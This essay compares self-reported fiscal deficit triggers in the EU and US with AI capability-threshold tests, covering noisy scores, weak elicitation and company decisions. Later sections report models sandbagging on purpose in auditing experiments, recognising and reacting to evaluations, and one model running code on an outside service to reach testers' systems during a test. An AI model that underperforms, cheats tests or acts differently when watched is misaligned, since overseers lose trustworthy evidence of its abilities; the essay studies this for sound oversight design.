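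Congress has overridden the trigger both to restrict benefits and to extend them. In 1981 it raised the thresholds by a percentage point and abolished a national trigger that had switched benefits on in every state at once. The higher thresholds took effect in 1982, during a severe recession. Congress has also passed a temporary extension of benefits in every recession since 1958, including all those since the automatic programme began. The extra weeks it added during the pandemic did not depend on a state's unemployment rate.

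The automatic rule has set a minimum level of spending, and legislators have decided during each recession how much to add. Better thresholds might reduce the need for these additions but probably wouldn't end them. Sahm acknowledges that fully automatic payments could make politicians look inactive in a recession, which gives them a reason to pass their own measures even when the rule is working.

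## Deficit limits that governments measure and forecast for themselves

The European Union's deficit trigger depends on a figure that each government compiles for itself, unlike the American unemployment rate. The Maastricht Treaty of 1992 limited annual deficits to 3 percent of national output and total debt to 60 percent.

Twice a year, each government sends the European Commission, the Union's executive, its figures for the past four years and a forecast for the current one. Eurostat, the Commission's statistical office, checks and publishes the past figures. If a deficit exceeds the limit, the Commission can recommend an *excessive deficit procedure*. The member states' finance ministers then vote on a deadline for correcting the deficit, and they can eventually fine a country that uses the euro.

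Buiter concluded in *Should We Worry About the Fiscal Numerology of Maastricht?* that both limits were arbitrary. They are at least consistent with each other. If output grows by 5 percent a year before adjusting for inflation, a country with debt of 60 percent of output can borrow another 3 percent of output every year without raising that ratio. But this does not explain why the debt limit should be 60 percent.

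These governments, like AI developers, both report the figure and bear the burden of the response, so their history can show how self-reporters behave over decades under partial outside checks. But government borrowing leaves a second record to compare with the reported deficit, and a developer's tests do not, so this history cannot show how large the distortion would be for a developer.

### How the limit changed deficits

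In European data from 1970 to 2017, deficits averaged 2.7 percent of output in countries and years with the limit and 3.0 percent in those without it. This small difference may not reflect the limit's effect, because countries that adopted the limit also differed from the others in income, debt and much else.

Caselli and Wingender (2018), in *Bunching at 3 Percent*, therefore built a fairer comparison. They estimated how likely a country was to adopt the limit in a given year, using its past deficits, debt, inflation, income, trade and the age of its population. They then gave more weight to cases without the limit that looked like adopters, such as Slovakia in 2002, two years before it joined the Union. They used the deficits in these reweighted cases to estimate what members would have run without the limit.

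About 20 percent of budgets moved into a middle range, between a deficit of 4.3 percent of output and a surplus of 3.3 percent. Of these, 86 percent would otherwise have had larger deficits, and the rest larger surpluses. The average balance improved by 1.5 percent of output, and the worst budgets improved by about 3 points. The largest surpluses shrank by about 1 point, an effect that Caselli and Wingender describe as small and not statistically significant.

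This bunching is looser than an excess of exam marks at exactly 50, because the range is nearly 8 points wide and includes deficits above the limit. Governments seem to have moved towards 3 percent, but if most of them had simply adjusted the final figure until it passed, we would expect deficits to cluster just inside the limit. But the method smooths the data, so it would have blurred a narrow spike at 3 percent.

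The result depends heavily on the reweighting, which raises the difference from 0.3 points to 1.5. Many countries also adopted the limit when they joined the Union, so Caselli and Wingender had to assume that membership did not improve budgets in other ways. They used the deficits in the official accounts, so some of the improvement could come from governments moving borrowing to places where it did not count toward the deficit.

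### Borrowing that does not count as a deficit

A government borrows to cover its deficit, so its debt should grow each year by roughly the amount of the deficit. The difference between the increase in debt and the deficit is called the *stock-flow adjustment*. Suppose a government borrows €2 billion to cover the losses of a state railway. If it records the payment as a subsidy, its deficit and its debt both rise by €2 billion. If it records the payment as a purchase of shares in the railway, its debt still rises by €2 billion but its deficit does not change, and the stock-flow adjustment is €2 billion. The accounting rules allow this only if the government expects a market return on the shares, and outsiders find it hard to check whether it does.

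Von Hagen and Wolff (2006), in *What do deficits tell us about debt?*, looked for such manoeuvres in the fifteen countries that belonged to the Union before 2004. From 1980 to 1997, stock-flow adjustments (borrowing that deficits do not explain) were unrelated to deficits, with a correlation of −0.03. In 1998 the Stability and Growth Pact made the deficit limit a permanent obligation for countries that had qualified for the euro. From then until 2003 the correlation was −0.53, meaning that governments with lower reported deficits tended to have larger adjustments.

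The same pattern can have an innocent cause. Finland used budget surpluses to buy financial assets instead of repaying debt, and by 2003 its debt exceeded the level implied by its past deficits by 64 percent of output. But the relationship remained when von Hagen and Wolff excluded Finland and the other countries that had done this.

Governments also differ in how transparent their budgets are. Alt, Lassen and Wehner (2014), in *It Isn't Just about Greece*, compared stock-flow adjustments in fourteen countries from 1990 to 2007 with an index of budget transparency, which covers practices such as independent audits and regular updates during the year. They estimate that the Pact increased stock-flow adjustments by about 4 percent of output in Greece, the least transparent country, but had no significant effect in the more transparent countries. Governments in those countries sometimes broke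 the limit, but they generally did so openly.

Elections and recessions had similar effects, again only where budgets were opaque. At the transparency level of Italy and Portugal, each year closer to an election added about 0.5 percent of output to the adjustment. In 2002, an election year in Portugal, Eurostat challenged the government for classifying as share purchases some €7.4 billion of subsidies to seven public companies, including the Lisbon metro.

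The study has only one transparency score for each country, so it cannot show what happens when a country becomes more transparent. Less transparent countries may have other weaknesses that explain the manoeuvres. But the pattern held when Alt and colleagues removed Greece from the data, and it fits the theory that those who report on themselves hide a breach when hiding it is easy, and otherwise either comply or break the rule openly.

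### The Greek revisions

Greece went beyond generous classification and reported incorrect figures. The table shows its deficits, as a percentage of output, before and after the main corrections, which come from Eurostat (2004) and the European Commission's *Report on Greek Government Deficit and Debt Statistics* (2010).

| Year | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 1.8 | 3.4 |
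| 2000 | 2.0 | 4.1 |
| 2001 | 1.4 | 3.7 |
| 2002 | 1.4 | 3.7 |
| 2003 | 1.7 | 4.6 |
| 2008 | 5.0 | 7.7 |

The first five corrections each moved a deficit from below the limit to above it. The figure for 1999 mattered most, because the other governments had relied on that year's budget when they admitted Greece to the euro. In the figures for 2000 to 2003, almost 90 percent of the correction came from military spending that Greece had not fully recorded and from overestimates of its social security funds' surplus and its tax revenue.

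Eurostat had questioned Greek figures for years, but the full correction came only after a new government, elected in 2004, ordered an audit. In October 2009, another new government raised the reported deficit for 2008 and the forecast for 2009, the latter from 3.7 to 12.5 percent. Recession and overspending explain part of the increase in the forecast. Eurostat put the 2009 deficit at 13.6 percent the following April, according to ForexLive, and later revisions took it above 15 percent. A new government can blame its predecessor for a bad figure, which an AI company's management can rarely do.

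Between the two episodes, Eurostat visited Greece ten times and published five formal reservations about its data, but it had no power to audit the underlying accounts. The Commission's report acknowledges that the system assumed good faith and that "deliberate misreporting or fraud is not foreseen in the regulation". It also found that the Greek statistics office was not independent of the finance ministry, and that officials had sometimes exchanged figures by telephone without a written record.

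The Union then gave Eurostat stronger powers of inspection and introduced fines for misreporting. In 2015 it fined Spain about €19 million because the regional government of Valencia had left health spending out of its accounts for years. It has never fined a country for running an excessive deficit. A false report is easier to punish than a large deficit because a government cannot plead that a recession forced it to misreport.

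Honest measurement can be risky for the person who does it. Andreas Georgiou, who ran the reformed Greek statistics office, produced deficit figures that Eurostat accepted without reservation. Greek prosecutors nevertheless pursued him for years, and in 2017 a court gave him a suspended sentence for sending the 2009 figure to Eurostat without his board's approval.

### How much of the improvement was real

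Debt figures give a rough way to separate real restraint from relabelling, because governments still have to finance the spending they relabel. Von Hagen and Wolff estimated that after 1998, when a government's deficit was lower by 1 percent of output, its stock-flow adjustment (the change in debt that the deficit doesn't explain) was higher by about 0.3 percent of output. Its debt therefore grew by only about 0.7 percent of output less. On this estimate, about 70 percent of the reduction in the deficit came from real restraint, and the rest was offset by borrowing outside the deficit.

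The split was much worse for the part of the deficit that comes from the business cycle. The two amounts offset each other almost completely there, so a lower deficit hardly reduced the growth of debt. This makes sense if governments relabel most during recessions, when real cuts would hurt most.

Von Hagen and Wolff also found that debt accumulated more slowly after 1998, by almost 3 percent of output a year after allowing for stock-flow adjustments. They credit the rules, but they compared two periods, and interest rates had also fallen. Together with Caselli and Wingender's comparison, their finding is still reasonable evidence that the limit restrained borrowing.

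Much of that restraint came from governments that were breaking the limit. Caselli and Wingender estimate that countries with deficits above 10 percent would have had deficits more than 4 points larger without the limit. This estimate also assumes that countries would have kept the same ranking from worst to best budget. Countries just inside the limit also tightened their budgets by about 1 point, perhaps to leave themselves a margin. Counting only breaches would miss both effects. In 2008, before the worst of the financial crisis reached their budgets, only 11 of the 27 members met the treaty's fiscal limits.

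Counting only the average effect would also mislead, in the other direction. Greece probably ran smaller deficits than it would have without a limit, but the false figures let its debts grow for years without a proper response. A developer would pose a similar problem if it adopted better safeguards because of a threshold but hid the one model that crossed it.

### Optimistic forecasts

A government that is over the deficit limit can avoid cuts by forecasting that it will soon be back under it. Suppose its deficit is 4 percent this year and it forecasts 2.8 percent next year because it expects strong growth. If the deficit turns out to be 4.5 percent, it can blame the economy and publish another optimistic forecast. Nobody can prove the first forecast false when the government makes it, and Eurostat checks only past figures.

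*Over-optimistic official forecasts and fiscal rules in the eurozone* (Frankel and Schreger, 2013) compares official forecasts with outcomes in 17 European countries, mostly from 1999 to 2011. On average, the forecasts were too optimistic by 0.5 percent of output one year ahead, 1.3 percent two years ahead and 2.4 percent three years ahead. The bias was larger in booms, which governments tended to treat as permanent.

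Euro countries that were already over the limit also made more optimistic forecasts than countries outside the euro with deficits above 3 percent, by about 1.7 points one year ahead and over 2 points two years ahead. Before the financial crisis, euro governments forecast a breach two years ahead only once. Yet euro countries exceeded 3 percent more often than countries outside the euro.

The obvious explanation is that only euro members faced possible fines and public reprimands. Euro governments with large deficits were unusually optimistic, but the data cannot show whether their optimism jumped once they passed the 3 percent limit. When Frankel and Schreger allowed the bias in euro countries to grow with the size of the deficit, the separate effect of being over the limit fell to 0.2 points at one year and was no longer statistically significant.

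Some countries have *fiscal councils*, public bodies independent of the government that produce or check budget forecasts. Among euro countries over the limit, those with an independent forecaster had official forecasts that were 2.7 points less biased one year ahead and 2.8 points less biased two years ahead. This was enough to remove the extra bias, even though no European government in the study was legally required to use a council's forecasts. Presumably a government would be embarrassed to publish a much rosier forecast than the council's.

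Frankel and Schreger warn that countries that value honest forecasts may be more likely to create a council, so the councils may deserve only part of the credit. Since 2013, EU law has required euro-area governments to base their budgets on economic forecasts that an independent body has produced or endorsed. A developer that predicts how soon its models will reach a threshold has the same reason to be optimistic. An outside body could publish a competing estimate even if it had no power to overrule the developer.

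### France and Germany in 2003

Accurate figures do not help if nobody acts on them. In 2003 France and Germany openly reported deficits of around 4 percent of GDP. The Commission recommended moving both countries to the stage before fines. On 25 November the finance ministers declined and put the procedures on hold. Each country could vote on the other's case, and several other governments expected to need similar leniency.

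The Commission took the ministers to the European Court of Justice. In July 2004 the court annulled their decision to put the procedures on hold, because they had not followed the rules for doing so. But it held that the ministers' failure to adopt the Commission's recommendations was not a decision it could annul, so it could not make them adopt those recommendations.

In 2005 the governments relaxed the Pact by extending deadlines and accepting more justifications for excess deficits. The two largest economies in the euro had already shown that they could avoid the required response, and smaller countries almost certainly noticed. Some of the changes were sensible, since cutting spending in a weak economy can make a recession worse. But the governments changed the rule straight after breaking it, which made it hard to tell whether they were fixing a flaw or excusing their own breach.

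In 2011 the governments tried to fix the voting problem by making several kinds of penalty proposed by the Commission take effect unless a large majority of ministers rejected them. This shifted the decision to the Commission, which was also lenient. In 2016, after ministers found that Spain and Portugal had taken no effective action on their deficits, the Commission recommended fines of zero and the ministers agreed.

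### An automatic trigger in the United States

The American Congress had tried to remove this kind of discretion in 1985. The Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act set deficit targets that fell from $172 billion in 1986 to zero in 1991. If the forecast deficit for the coming year exceeded its target by more than $10 billion, automatic cuts would close the gap, half from military spending and half from other programmes. Congress meant the cuts to be so unattractive that politicians would agree on a better way to reduce the deficit.

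The law originally gave the decisive calculation to the Comptroller General, the head of the government's audit office. The budget offices of Congress and the president would each forecast the deficit, and the Comptroller General would settle their differences and determine the cuts, which the president then had to order.

In July 1986, the Supreme Court ruled seven to two in *Bowsher v. Synar* that this was unconstitutional, because Congress could remove the Comptroller General from office and such an official could not carry out a law on behalf of the executive. The following year, Congress gave the calculation to the president's budget office. The court was protecting the separation of powers, but its ruling also led to the trigger moving from a fairly independent auditor to an office that worked for one of the parties the trigger was supposed to constrain.

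Congress also postponed the balanced budget from 1991 to 1993 and raised the target for 1988 from $108 billion to $144 billion. Presidents' forecasts came suspiciously close to the targets, which would rarely happen by chance. President Reagan's budget for 1988 projected a deficit of $107.8 billion, just inside the original target, and President Bush's budget for 1991 projected $63.1 billion against a target of $64 billion. The actual deficits were $155 billion and $269 billion, though both budgets had assumed that Congress would accept the president's proposals, and in 1991 a recession and the rescue of failed savings banks added heavily to the deficit.

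The trigger depended on the forecast alone, so nothing happened if the deficit later turned out larger. Congress exploited this by moving a military payday from the start of the 1990 budget year to the end of the 1989 one. The test for 1989 was already over, so the change lowered the forecast deficit for 1990 without any penalty under the law. A rule that also tested the outcome, and deducted any excess from the next year's target, would have removed the advantage.

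By August 1990 the forecasts implied automatic cuts of about $85 billion. The threat of cuts that large no longer pushed politicians to reach a better agreement within the rule, because they preferred to change it. That autumn Congress and the president replaced the fixed deficit targets with limits on the spending that Congress approves each year and a requirement to offset the cost of new tax cuts and benefits. Politicians controlled these decisions directly, whereas the deficit also depended on the economy.

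The law had some effect before it collapsed. It triggered cuts of nearly $12 billion in 1986, and the deficit fell from about 5 percent of output that year to below 3 percent in 1989. Economic growth explains part of the fall, and the threat of cuts probably explains some of the rest, but we can't tell how much from a single case.

### Suspension in 2020 and the European rules in 2026

When the pandemic reached Europe, the Union's rules already included an exception, so governments did not have to ignore the limits. The *general escape clause*, adopted in 2011, lets governments depart from the normal budget requirements in a severe downturn affecting the whole Union. The Commission proposed using it in March 2020, and the finance ministers agreed within days. No single government could invoke the clause alone, and the emergency was obvious to everyone, so it was harder to abuse than a clause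 that lets a government judge its own case.

Ending the suspension took much longer. The ministers first expected it to last about a year, but war in Ukraine and high energy prices followed the pandemic, and the clause applied until the end of 2023. By then few governments wanted the old rules back. A reform took effect in April 2024, and that July the ministers opened procedures against seven countries. The clause had preserved the 3 percent limit through an emergency when enforcing it would have made no sense. But it set no date or level of recovery at which the suspension had to end, which made each extension easy.

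The reformed rules keep the limit but use a different trigger variable. Each government agrees on a multi-year path for its *net expenditure*, which excludes interest payments and some spending that rises automatically in recessions, and adjusts for changes in taxes. A government controls net expenditure more directly than its deficit, but outsiders cannot check the figure as easily because officials must estimate several of the adjustments.

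Belgium shows how the new system works. Its net expenditure is forecast to grow by 2.2 percent in 2026, below its ceiling of 2.5 percent, according to The Brussels Times' *European Commission sets up debt-and-deficit talks with Belgium for next Spring* (2026). The forecast for 2027 is 3.1 percent, above the ceiling, but Belgium still complies because a separate *national escape clause* allows it extra military spending worth 0.7 percent of output.

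In November 2026 ten countries were under an excessive deficit procedure. The Commission had put eight of the procedures on hold, including those for Belgium, France and Italy, according to ACTMedia's *European Commission suspends procedure on excessive deficit in Romania's case* (2026). It proposed tougher steps against the other two, Hungary and Bulgaria, because they were likely to miss their requirements for the year, as Budapest Business Journal's *EU Commission Proposes Escalating Hungary’s Excessive Deficit Procedure* (2026) reported. It recommended a fine for Bulgaria, which adopted the euro in January 2026, according to Mediapool's *ЕК предлага глоба за България заради несправяне със свръхдефицита* (2026). If ministers impose the fine, it will be the first under the rules for an excessive deficit.

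Compliance with the EU's fiscal rules is a weaker sign of a small deficit than it used to be. The Commission judged France's draft budget for 2027 compliant and Germany's at risk of breaking the rules, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forecasts sharp fiscal challenges by 2027, urges action on skills shortages* (2026). But the Commission expects France and Belgium to have the largest deficits in the euro area in 2028, at 5.7 percent of output, unless they change their policies. A country can now follow the rules for years with a deficit almost twice the 3 percent limit. A gradual path to the limit can still be a better plan than a sudden cut, and a government is more likely to keep to it.

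## How well AI capability tests can serve as triggers

Outsiders cannot check a developer's test scores against a second record, the way they can check a government's deficit against its debt, so they have to judge the test itself.

A score can be too low because of honest error, such as an unlucky choice of questions. The developer may also have put little effort into elicitation, either to save money or to avoid an unwelcome result. Or the model may underperform even when the testers try hard. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 show how large some of these shortfalls can be. But most of the experimenters had nothing to lose from a high score, so their results cannot show how often a developer would exploit them.

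### How a test produces a score

Testers choose a set of tasks, prepare a version of the model, and give it tools and a budget, usually counted in *tokens*, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. They run each task one or more times, score the results and average them. Preparing the model matters because a model that refuses to answer can look like one that is unable to. OpenAI's policy, as quoted by METR, therefore calls for a version that hardly ever refuses, run at its most capable settings.

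*evalci* (2026), a paper on software for analysing evaluations, points out that a test score is an estimate, because the tasks are only a sample of those the testers could have set. Suppose a model could solve half of all possible tasks of some kind. Its score on a test of 100 such tasks would have a *standard error* of 5 points, which means that about two-thirds of such tests would give a score between 45 and 55. Halving the standard error to 2.5 points would take 400 tasks.

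Repeating the same tasks improves the precision of a test score less than the number of results suggests. Ten attempts at each of 100 tasks produce 1,000 results, and treating them as independent gives a standard error of 1.6 points. But if the model either always solves or always fails each task, the repeats add no information and the standard error is still 5 points. According to *evalci*, the correct standard error can be more than three times the one that testers typically report.

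### How a noisy score affects a threshold

A model's true score is the average it would get over endless tests with fresh tasks. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at a true score of 70, and the test has a standard error of 5 points. If the threshold is also 70, a model with a true score of 70 will score below it half the time, even if nobody cheats.

Lowering the threshold to 60 as a safety buffer puts it two standard errors below the danger level. The test then misses the dangerous model only about 2 percent of the time. But a model whose true score is 55, well short of danger, reaches the threshold by chance 16 percent of the time.

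Developers often use several tests, and the rule for combining them can matter as much as the buffer. If any one of five independent tests can set off the trigger, the chance of a false alarm for the model at 55 rises from 16 to 58 percent. If two independent readings must both cross the threshold, the chance is under 3 percent, but a dangerous model becomes easier to miss because one low reading prevents the trigger from firing. The table compares these rules with averaging.

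| Rule, with the threshold at 60 | Missed alarm, model truly at 70 | False alarm, model truly at 55 |
|---|---|---|
| One test | 2.3% | 16% |
| Any one of five tests | almost never | 58% |
| Two tests must agree | 4.5% | 2.5% |
| Average of two tests | 0.2% | 8% |
| Average of four tests | under 0.01% | 2.3% |

Averaging four tests reduces both kinds of error, but only if the errors are independent. Tests of the same capability usually share the same model, tools and testers, so their errors tend to go in the same direction. If weak elicitation lowers every score by 12 points, a model truly at 70 will score 58 on average. One test then misses it 66 percent of the time, and the average of four tests misses it 79 percent of the time. The average misses more often because it varies less than a single score, so it is less likely to land above the threshold by chance.

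### How much elicitation changes a score

Giving a model a larger token budget can raise its test score by about 12 points. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. Most of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens added an average of 11.7 points on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics. On Humanity's Last Exam, which covers expert knowledge in many fields, raising it from 64,000 to 5 million tokens added 11.9 points.

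The gains varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath sample had only twelve problems. On HealthBench, a medical test, a much larger budget added only 0.3 points. On two software engineering tests the gain was at most 1.3 points, but the usual budgets for those tests were already large. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports a gain of about 25 percent on the same two tests, mainly because it measures from a starting budget of 1 million tokens. A score therefore means little unless the developer also reports the budget.

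Letting models submit more than one answer also raised scores by 6 to 17 points, depending on the test. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 9 points without feedback and 25 when models learned whether each answer was right. McFadyen and colleagues credited a model with its best answer even if it later replaced that answer with a worse one, so some of the gain would be useless to a person who couldn't recognise the right answer. A test for a weapons threshold should ideally give the model only as much feedback as a real attacker could get.

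The number of tokens a model can use in a test can determine whether it crosses a threshold. AISI estimates the length of the longest hacking tasks that models complete 80 percent of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. For the best models, raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million increased the estimate from roughly 2 hours to 14. If the threshold were a full working day, these models would cross it only with the higher limit.

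Small token budgets cut off the longest tasks first, because those tasks need the most tokens. AISI runs a simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model finished it with fewer than 30 million tokens. Newer models also gain more from extra budget than older ones, so a buffer based on last year's models may be too narrow for this year's.

In AISI's cyber tests, each doubling of the budget added about the same number of points to the success rate, though the samples were too small to measure the gain precisely. If each doubling added 3 points, a developer that tested with a sixteenth of an attacker's budget would understate the attacker's success rate by 12 points. Another AISI study found that performance did not level off up to 100 million tokens, and the person running the model needed no special skill to get the extra performance.

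A score that is still rising when the test stops is only a lower bound on what the model can do. The score can also go out of date as better tools and methods appear. OpenAI's policy acknowledges this, and Anthropic's 2025 policy called for a new comprehensive assessment once six months' worth of elicitation improvements had accumulated.

When a developer uses weak elicitation, it is hard to tell whether the aim was to lower the score or just to save money. The earlier calculation of buffer width assumed that the developer loses something with every point it takes off a score. In practice, taking off the first dozen points might save it money, since it spends less on elicitation and can say that it followed published practice.

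### Saturated tests and real-world harm

A test becomes *saturated* when most models score near the top. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, both released in 2026, scored near 100 percent in AISI's cyber evaluations, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. A saturated test cannot distinguish between two models that both score 99, though their capabilities may differ greatly. If the threshold is 60, the trigger fires for every new model, and the developer must either treat them all as dangerous or rely on its own judgement.

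Harder tests solve this problem for a while. But a score of 60 on the old test has no exact equivalent on the new one, so someone has to choose a new threshold, and a developer that chooses it could relax the commitment.

Scores can also be too high, because models sometimes cheat. A configuration mistake made one AISI test impossible to solve, and a model taking it ran code on an outside service to try to reach the testers' own systems. AISI treats its counts of cheating as lower bounds because its monitor may miss some cases. Undetected cheating causes a false alarm about the skill being tested, although it may reveal a different worrying skill.

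Even an accurate test score does not show how much harm a model could do. Trials that compare novices working with and without the model give a better indication. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) argues that such trials should reverse the usual priorities of behavioural science, because overlooking a dangerous model is worse than raising a false alarm. They should have at least a 95 percent chance of detecting the smallest effect that matters for safety.

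Detecting whether a model helps novices takes many participants. Suppose 10 percent of novices can complete a laboratory task alone and 20 percent can do so with the model's help. To detect this difference 95 percent of the time, a trial needs more than 300 people in each group. A trial with 20 people in each group would usually find no significant difference, and a developer could present that as reassuring. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* calls for positive evidence that the effect is smaller than a limit set in advance, which a nonsignificant result does not provide.

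Small tests also make it hard to tell whether safeguards have improved, which matters when a developer decides that it has completed the response. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) considers a model that gives unsafe answers 1 percent of the time and a new version that does so half as often. Eight widely used test sets had a 15 to 59 percent chance of detecting the improvement. An 80 percent chance would require about 3,700 questions for each version. It is easier to show that one model's rate of unsafe answers is below a fixed limit, and some of the eight test sets are large enough for that.

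### Models that underperform on purpose

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) examined whether testers can tell when a model is sandbagging. One team prepared five models. It trained two to do badly on certain tests and kept the other three performing normally, though it could give them odd habits as a distraction. A second team spent up to 160 person-hours trying to identify the sandbaggers. It caught one, missed the other and wrongly flagged all three normal models, so it classified only one of the five correctly. With up to 80 more hours and permission to train the models, it got two right. Tossing a coin for each model would get 2.5 right on average.

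The testers were much better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. Training a sandbagging model on a single correct example of the task restored its full performance. The same training sometimes raised the scores of models that were not sandbagging, so an improvement did not prove sandbagging. This uncertainty matters less for a trigger, which depends on how well the model can perform, not why it scored badly before. If an attacker could train the model in the same way, the higher score is the relevant one even if the model was not sandbagging.

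The result may not carry over to models that learn to sandbag without anyone intending it. Taylor and colleagues trained their models to sandbag, as a malicious developer might, and they warn that this kind of sandbagging may be easier to remove. Both sandbagging models also came from the same original model, and one game with five models is too small a sample to estimate error rates.

More capable models may be better at sandbagging. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which models that reasoned and followed instructions better were also more prone to underperform when told to. According to CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models could sometimes sandbag when prompted, but had no evidence that they did so spontaneously. On this evidence, weak elicitation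 is a better-documented cause of low scores than sandbagging, although testers who struggle to detect sandbagging could have missed real cases.

### Models that recognise a test

A model that can tell a test from ordinary use could behave differently in each. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed twelve models records of tests and of real conversations and asked which were which. Given one of each, the models would rate the test as more test-like 76 to 89 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The newest model from each of the three commercial developers in the study did better than its predecessors. The study did not measure whether models think about this distinction without being asked, or whether they act on it.

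There is evidence that some models consider, unprompted, whether they are being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, December 2026) describes an AISI test in which a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 percent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology news outlet 凤凰网科技, also gives this figure.

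An alignment evaluation examines whether a model behaves as its developer intends, not what it can do. A model can also consider that it is being tested and still do its best. The 96 percent figure therefore does not show that Mythos 5.2's capability scores were too low. It does mean testers can no longer assume that a model will mistake a test for real work.

Anthropic's own audits give a lower figure on a stricter measure, which is whether awareness of being tested shaped a substantive choice. For Mythos 5.2, an automated review of the model's internal workings found that it had in 43 percent of the audit records. The figures for three earlier models were between 32 and 36 percent. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic says little about how large this influence was or in which direction it went. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026)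 lists as a limitation of its risk assessment that such awareness may be more common than the company believes.

Experiments have produced conflicting results on how much a model's awareness of being tested changes its behaviour. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites work by OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research in which suppressing a model's reasoning about its situation increased covert misbehaviour, while adding thoughts about being tested reduced it. But *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites another study in which adding or removing such thoughts had at most small effects on the answers of openly available models. The OpenAI and Apollo result is about misbehaviour, so it gives little guidance on how much awareness might lower a capability score.

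### Which remedies address which errors

The right remedy depends on why the score is low, as the table shows.

| Remedy | Honest error | Developer's weak effort | Model's own underperformance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated tests | reduce chance errors | little help if the effort stays weak | little help if the model does the same each time |
| Safety buffer | works if wide enough | works for small gaps | unreliable, because the gap may be of any size |
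| Required elicitation effort | reduces errors from poor set-up | most direct remedy | helps if it includes training the model |
| Outside testers | can find faulty tests | have less reason to want a low score | help if they can train the model |

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI already requires companies that sign it to use at least "state-of-the-art" methods, including suitable budgets and further training, to reduce both weak elicitation and sandbagging. People can disagree about what counts as state of the art, and outsiders can judge only what companies disclose. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares the published practices of eight companies with this requirement. A rule that set a minimum budget, or required testing to continue until the score stopped rising, would be easier to check.

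A developer could also register its tests, budget and threshold with an outside body before it sees any results, so that it could not quietly drop the test that produced the highest score. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* suggests that national AI institutes run a secure registry for trials with human participants, and the same registry could cover automated tests.

Outside testers need enough access and money to do better than the developer. In Taylor and colleagues' experiment, independent testers who could not train the models did very badly, and AISI warns that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive". A tester with a small budget could get a lower score from the model than the developer does, which would make the model look safer than it is.

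When two testers get different scores, the way to combine them should depend on why they differ. Repeated runs of the same set-up differ by luck, so the rule should average them. Different set-ups also differ in how well they draw out the model's ability, so the rule should use the highest of those averages. In the example with a threshold of 60, suppose there are five equally good set-ups and testers run each one four times. A model whose true score is 55 would then cause a false alarm 11 percent of the time, compared with 58 percent if testers ran each set-up only once. This takes twenty tests, but a single weak set-up can no longer prevent the trigger from firing.

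## How AI companies have decided whether a threshold was crossed

In the biggest decisions so far, no single test score settled whether a model had crossed a threshold. Each company had to judge how much doubt about a model was enough to require a response. The companies tested their own models and chose which results to publish, so the record shows what they did and the reasons they gave, but not what an outsider with all the data would have decided.

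### Anthropic's weapons safeguards in May 2025

On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards, the protections it had promised for the weapons threshold. Anthropic said it could not rule out that the model could significantly help a novice build a weapon, though it had ruled this out for every earlier model. It had not concluded that the model could give such help, but under the rule it had adopted in 2024, being unable to rule it out was enough to require the safeguards.

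Holden Karnofsky, who had joined Anthropic that January to work on the policy, wrote in February 2026 that compelling evidence of high risk was still lacking, nine months after the activation and despite a well-funded randomised trial by the company. He expected companies to spend a long time in a "grey zone" where they can show neither that risk is low nor that it is high. The activation may therefore have been a false alarm, or a correct precaution against a danger that is hard to prove.

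Karnofsky counts the episode as a partial success. Reliably blocking dangerous answers took work from many teams that had other priorities, and he believes Anthropic would not have got as far without a public promise to meet. He attributes this to a target that was ambitious but achievable.

On 14 May, eight days before the release, Anthropic made part of the target easier to meet by narrowing the security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders, such as skilled employees with access to the model. The standard had previously excluded only insiders controlled by a state. The company reasoned that the weapons danger came from large numbers of users getting past the model's restrictions, and that the few employees capable of stealing the model hardly affected it. That argument is plausible, but Karnofsky thought that stopping such employees would have been unrealistic in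 the time available, so without the change Anthropic might have had to delay the release or admit that it had missed its own standard.

The safeguards also had a gap that outsiders could not see. From May 2025 until April 2026, the filters that block help with biological weapons did not run on 133 million chats with contractors, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic disclosed this in its Risk Report of August 2026. A cybersecurity commentator's reading of that report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), points out that the company had not noticed the gap earlier. A developer can act promptly when a trigger fires and still wrongly believe that its response is complete.

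### Precautionary decisions at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI rates a model "High" in biology if it could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats. In February 2025, the company wrote that its models were close to reaching this level. That July, it treated ChatGPT agent, a system that browses the web and runs code for its user, as High and activated the matching safeguards. Like Anthropic, OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the system met the definition.

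In February 2026, the programming model GPT-5.3-Codex became the first that OpenAI classified as High for cybersecurity, again as a precaution. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had broken its own framework by releasing the model without the protections against misaligned behaviour required at that level. OpenAI replied that the framework required those protections only if a model could also work independently for long periods, and that it did not believe GPT-5.3-Codex could. Both sides accepted the classification but disagreed about which protections it required.

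For each danger, Google DeepMind sets a critical capability level and a lower early-warning level as a safety buffer. In 2025 it reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed the early-warning level for cyberattacks but not the critical one. The company said that a revised model might reach the critical level within months and that it was speeding up work on safeguards. That November, it assessed Gemini 3 Pro as being between the same two levels.

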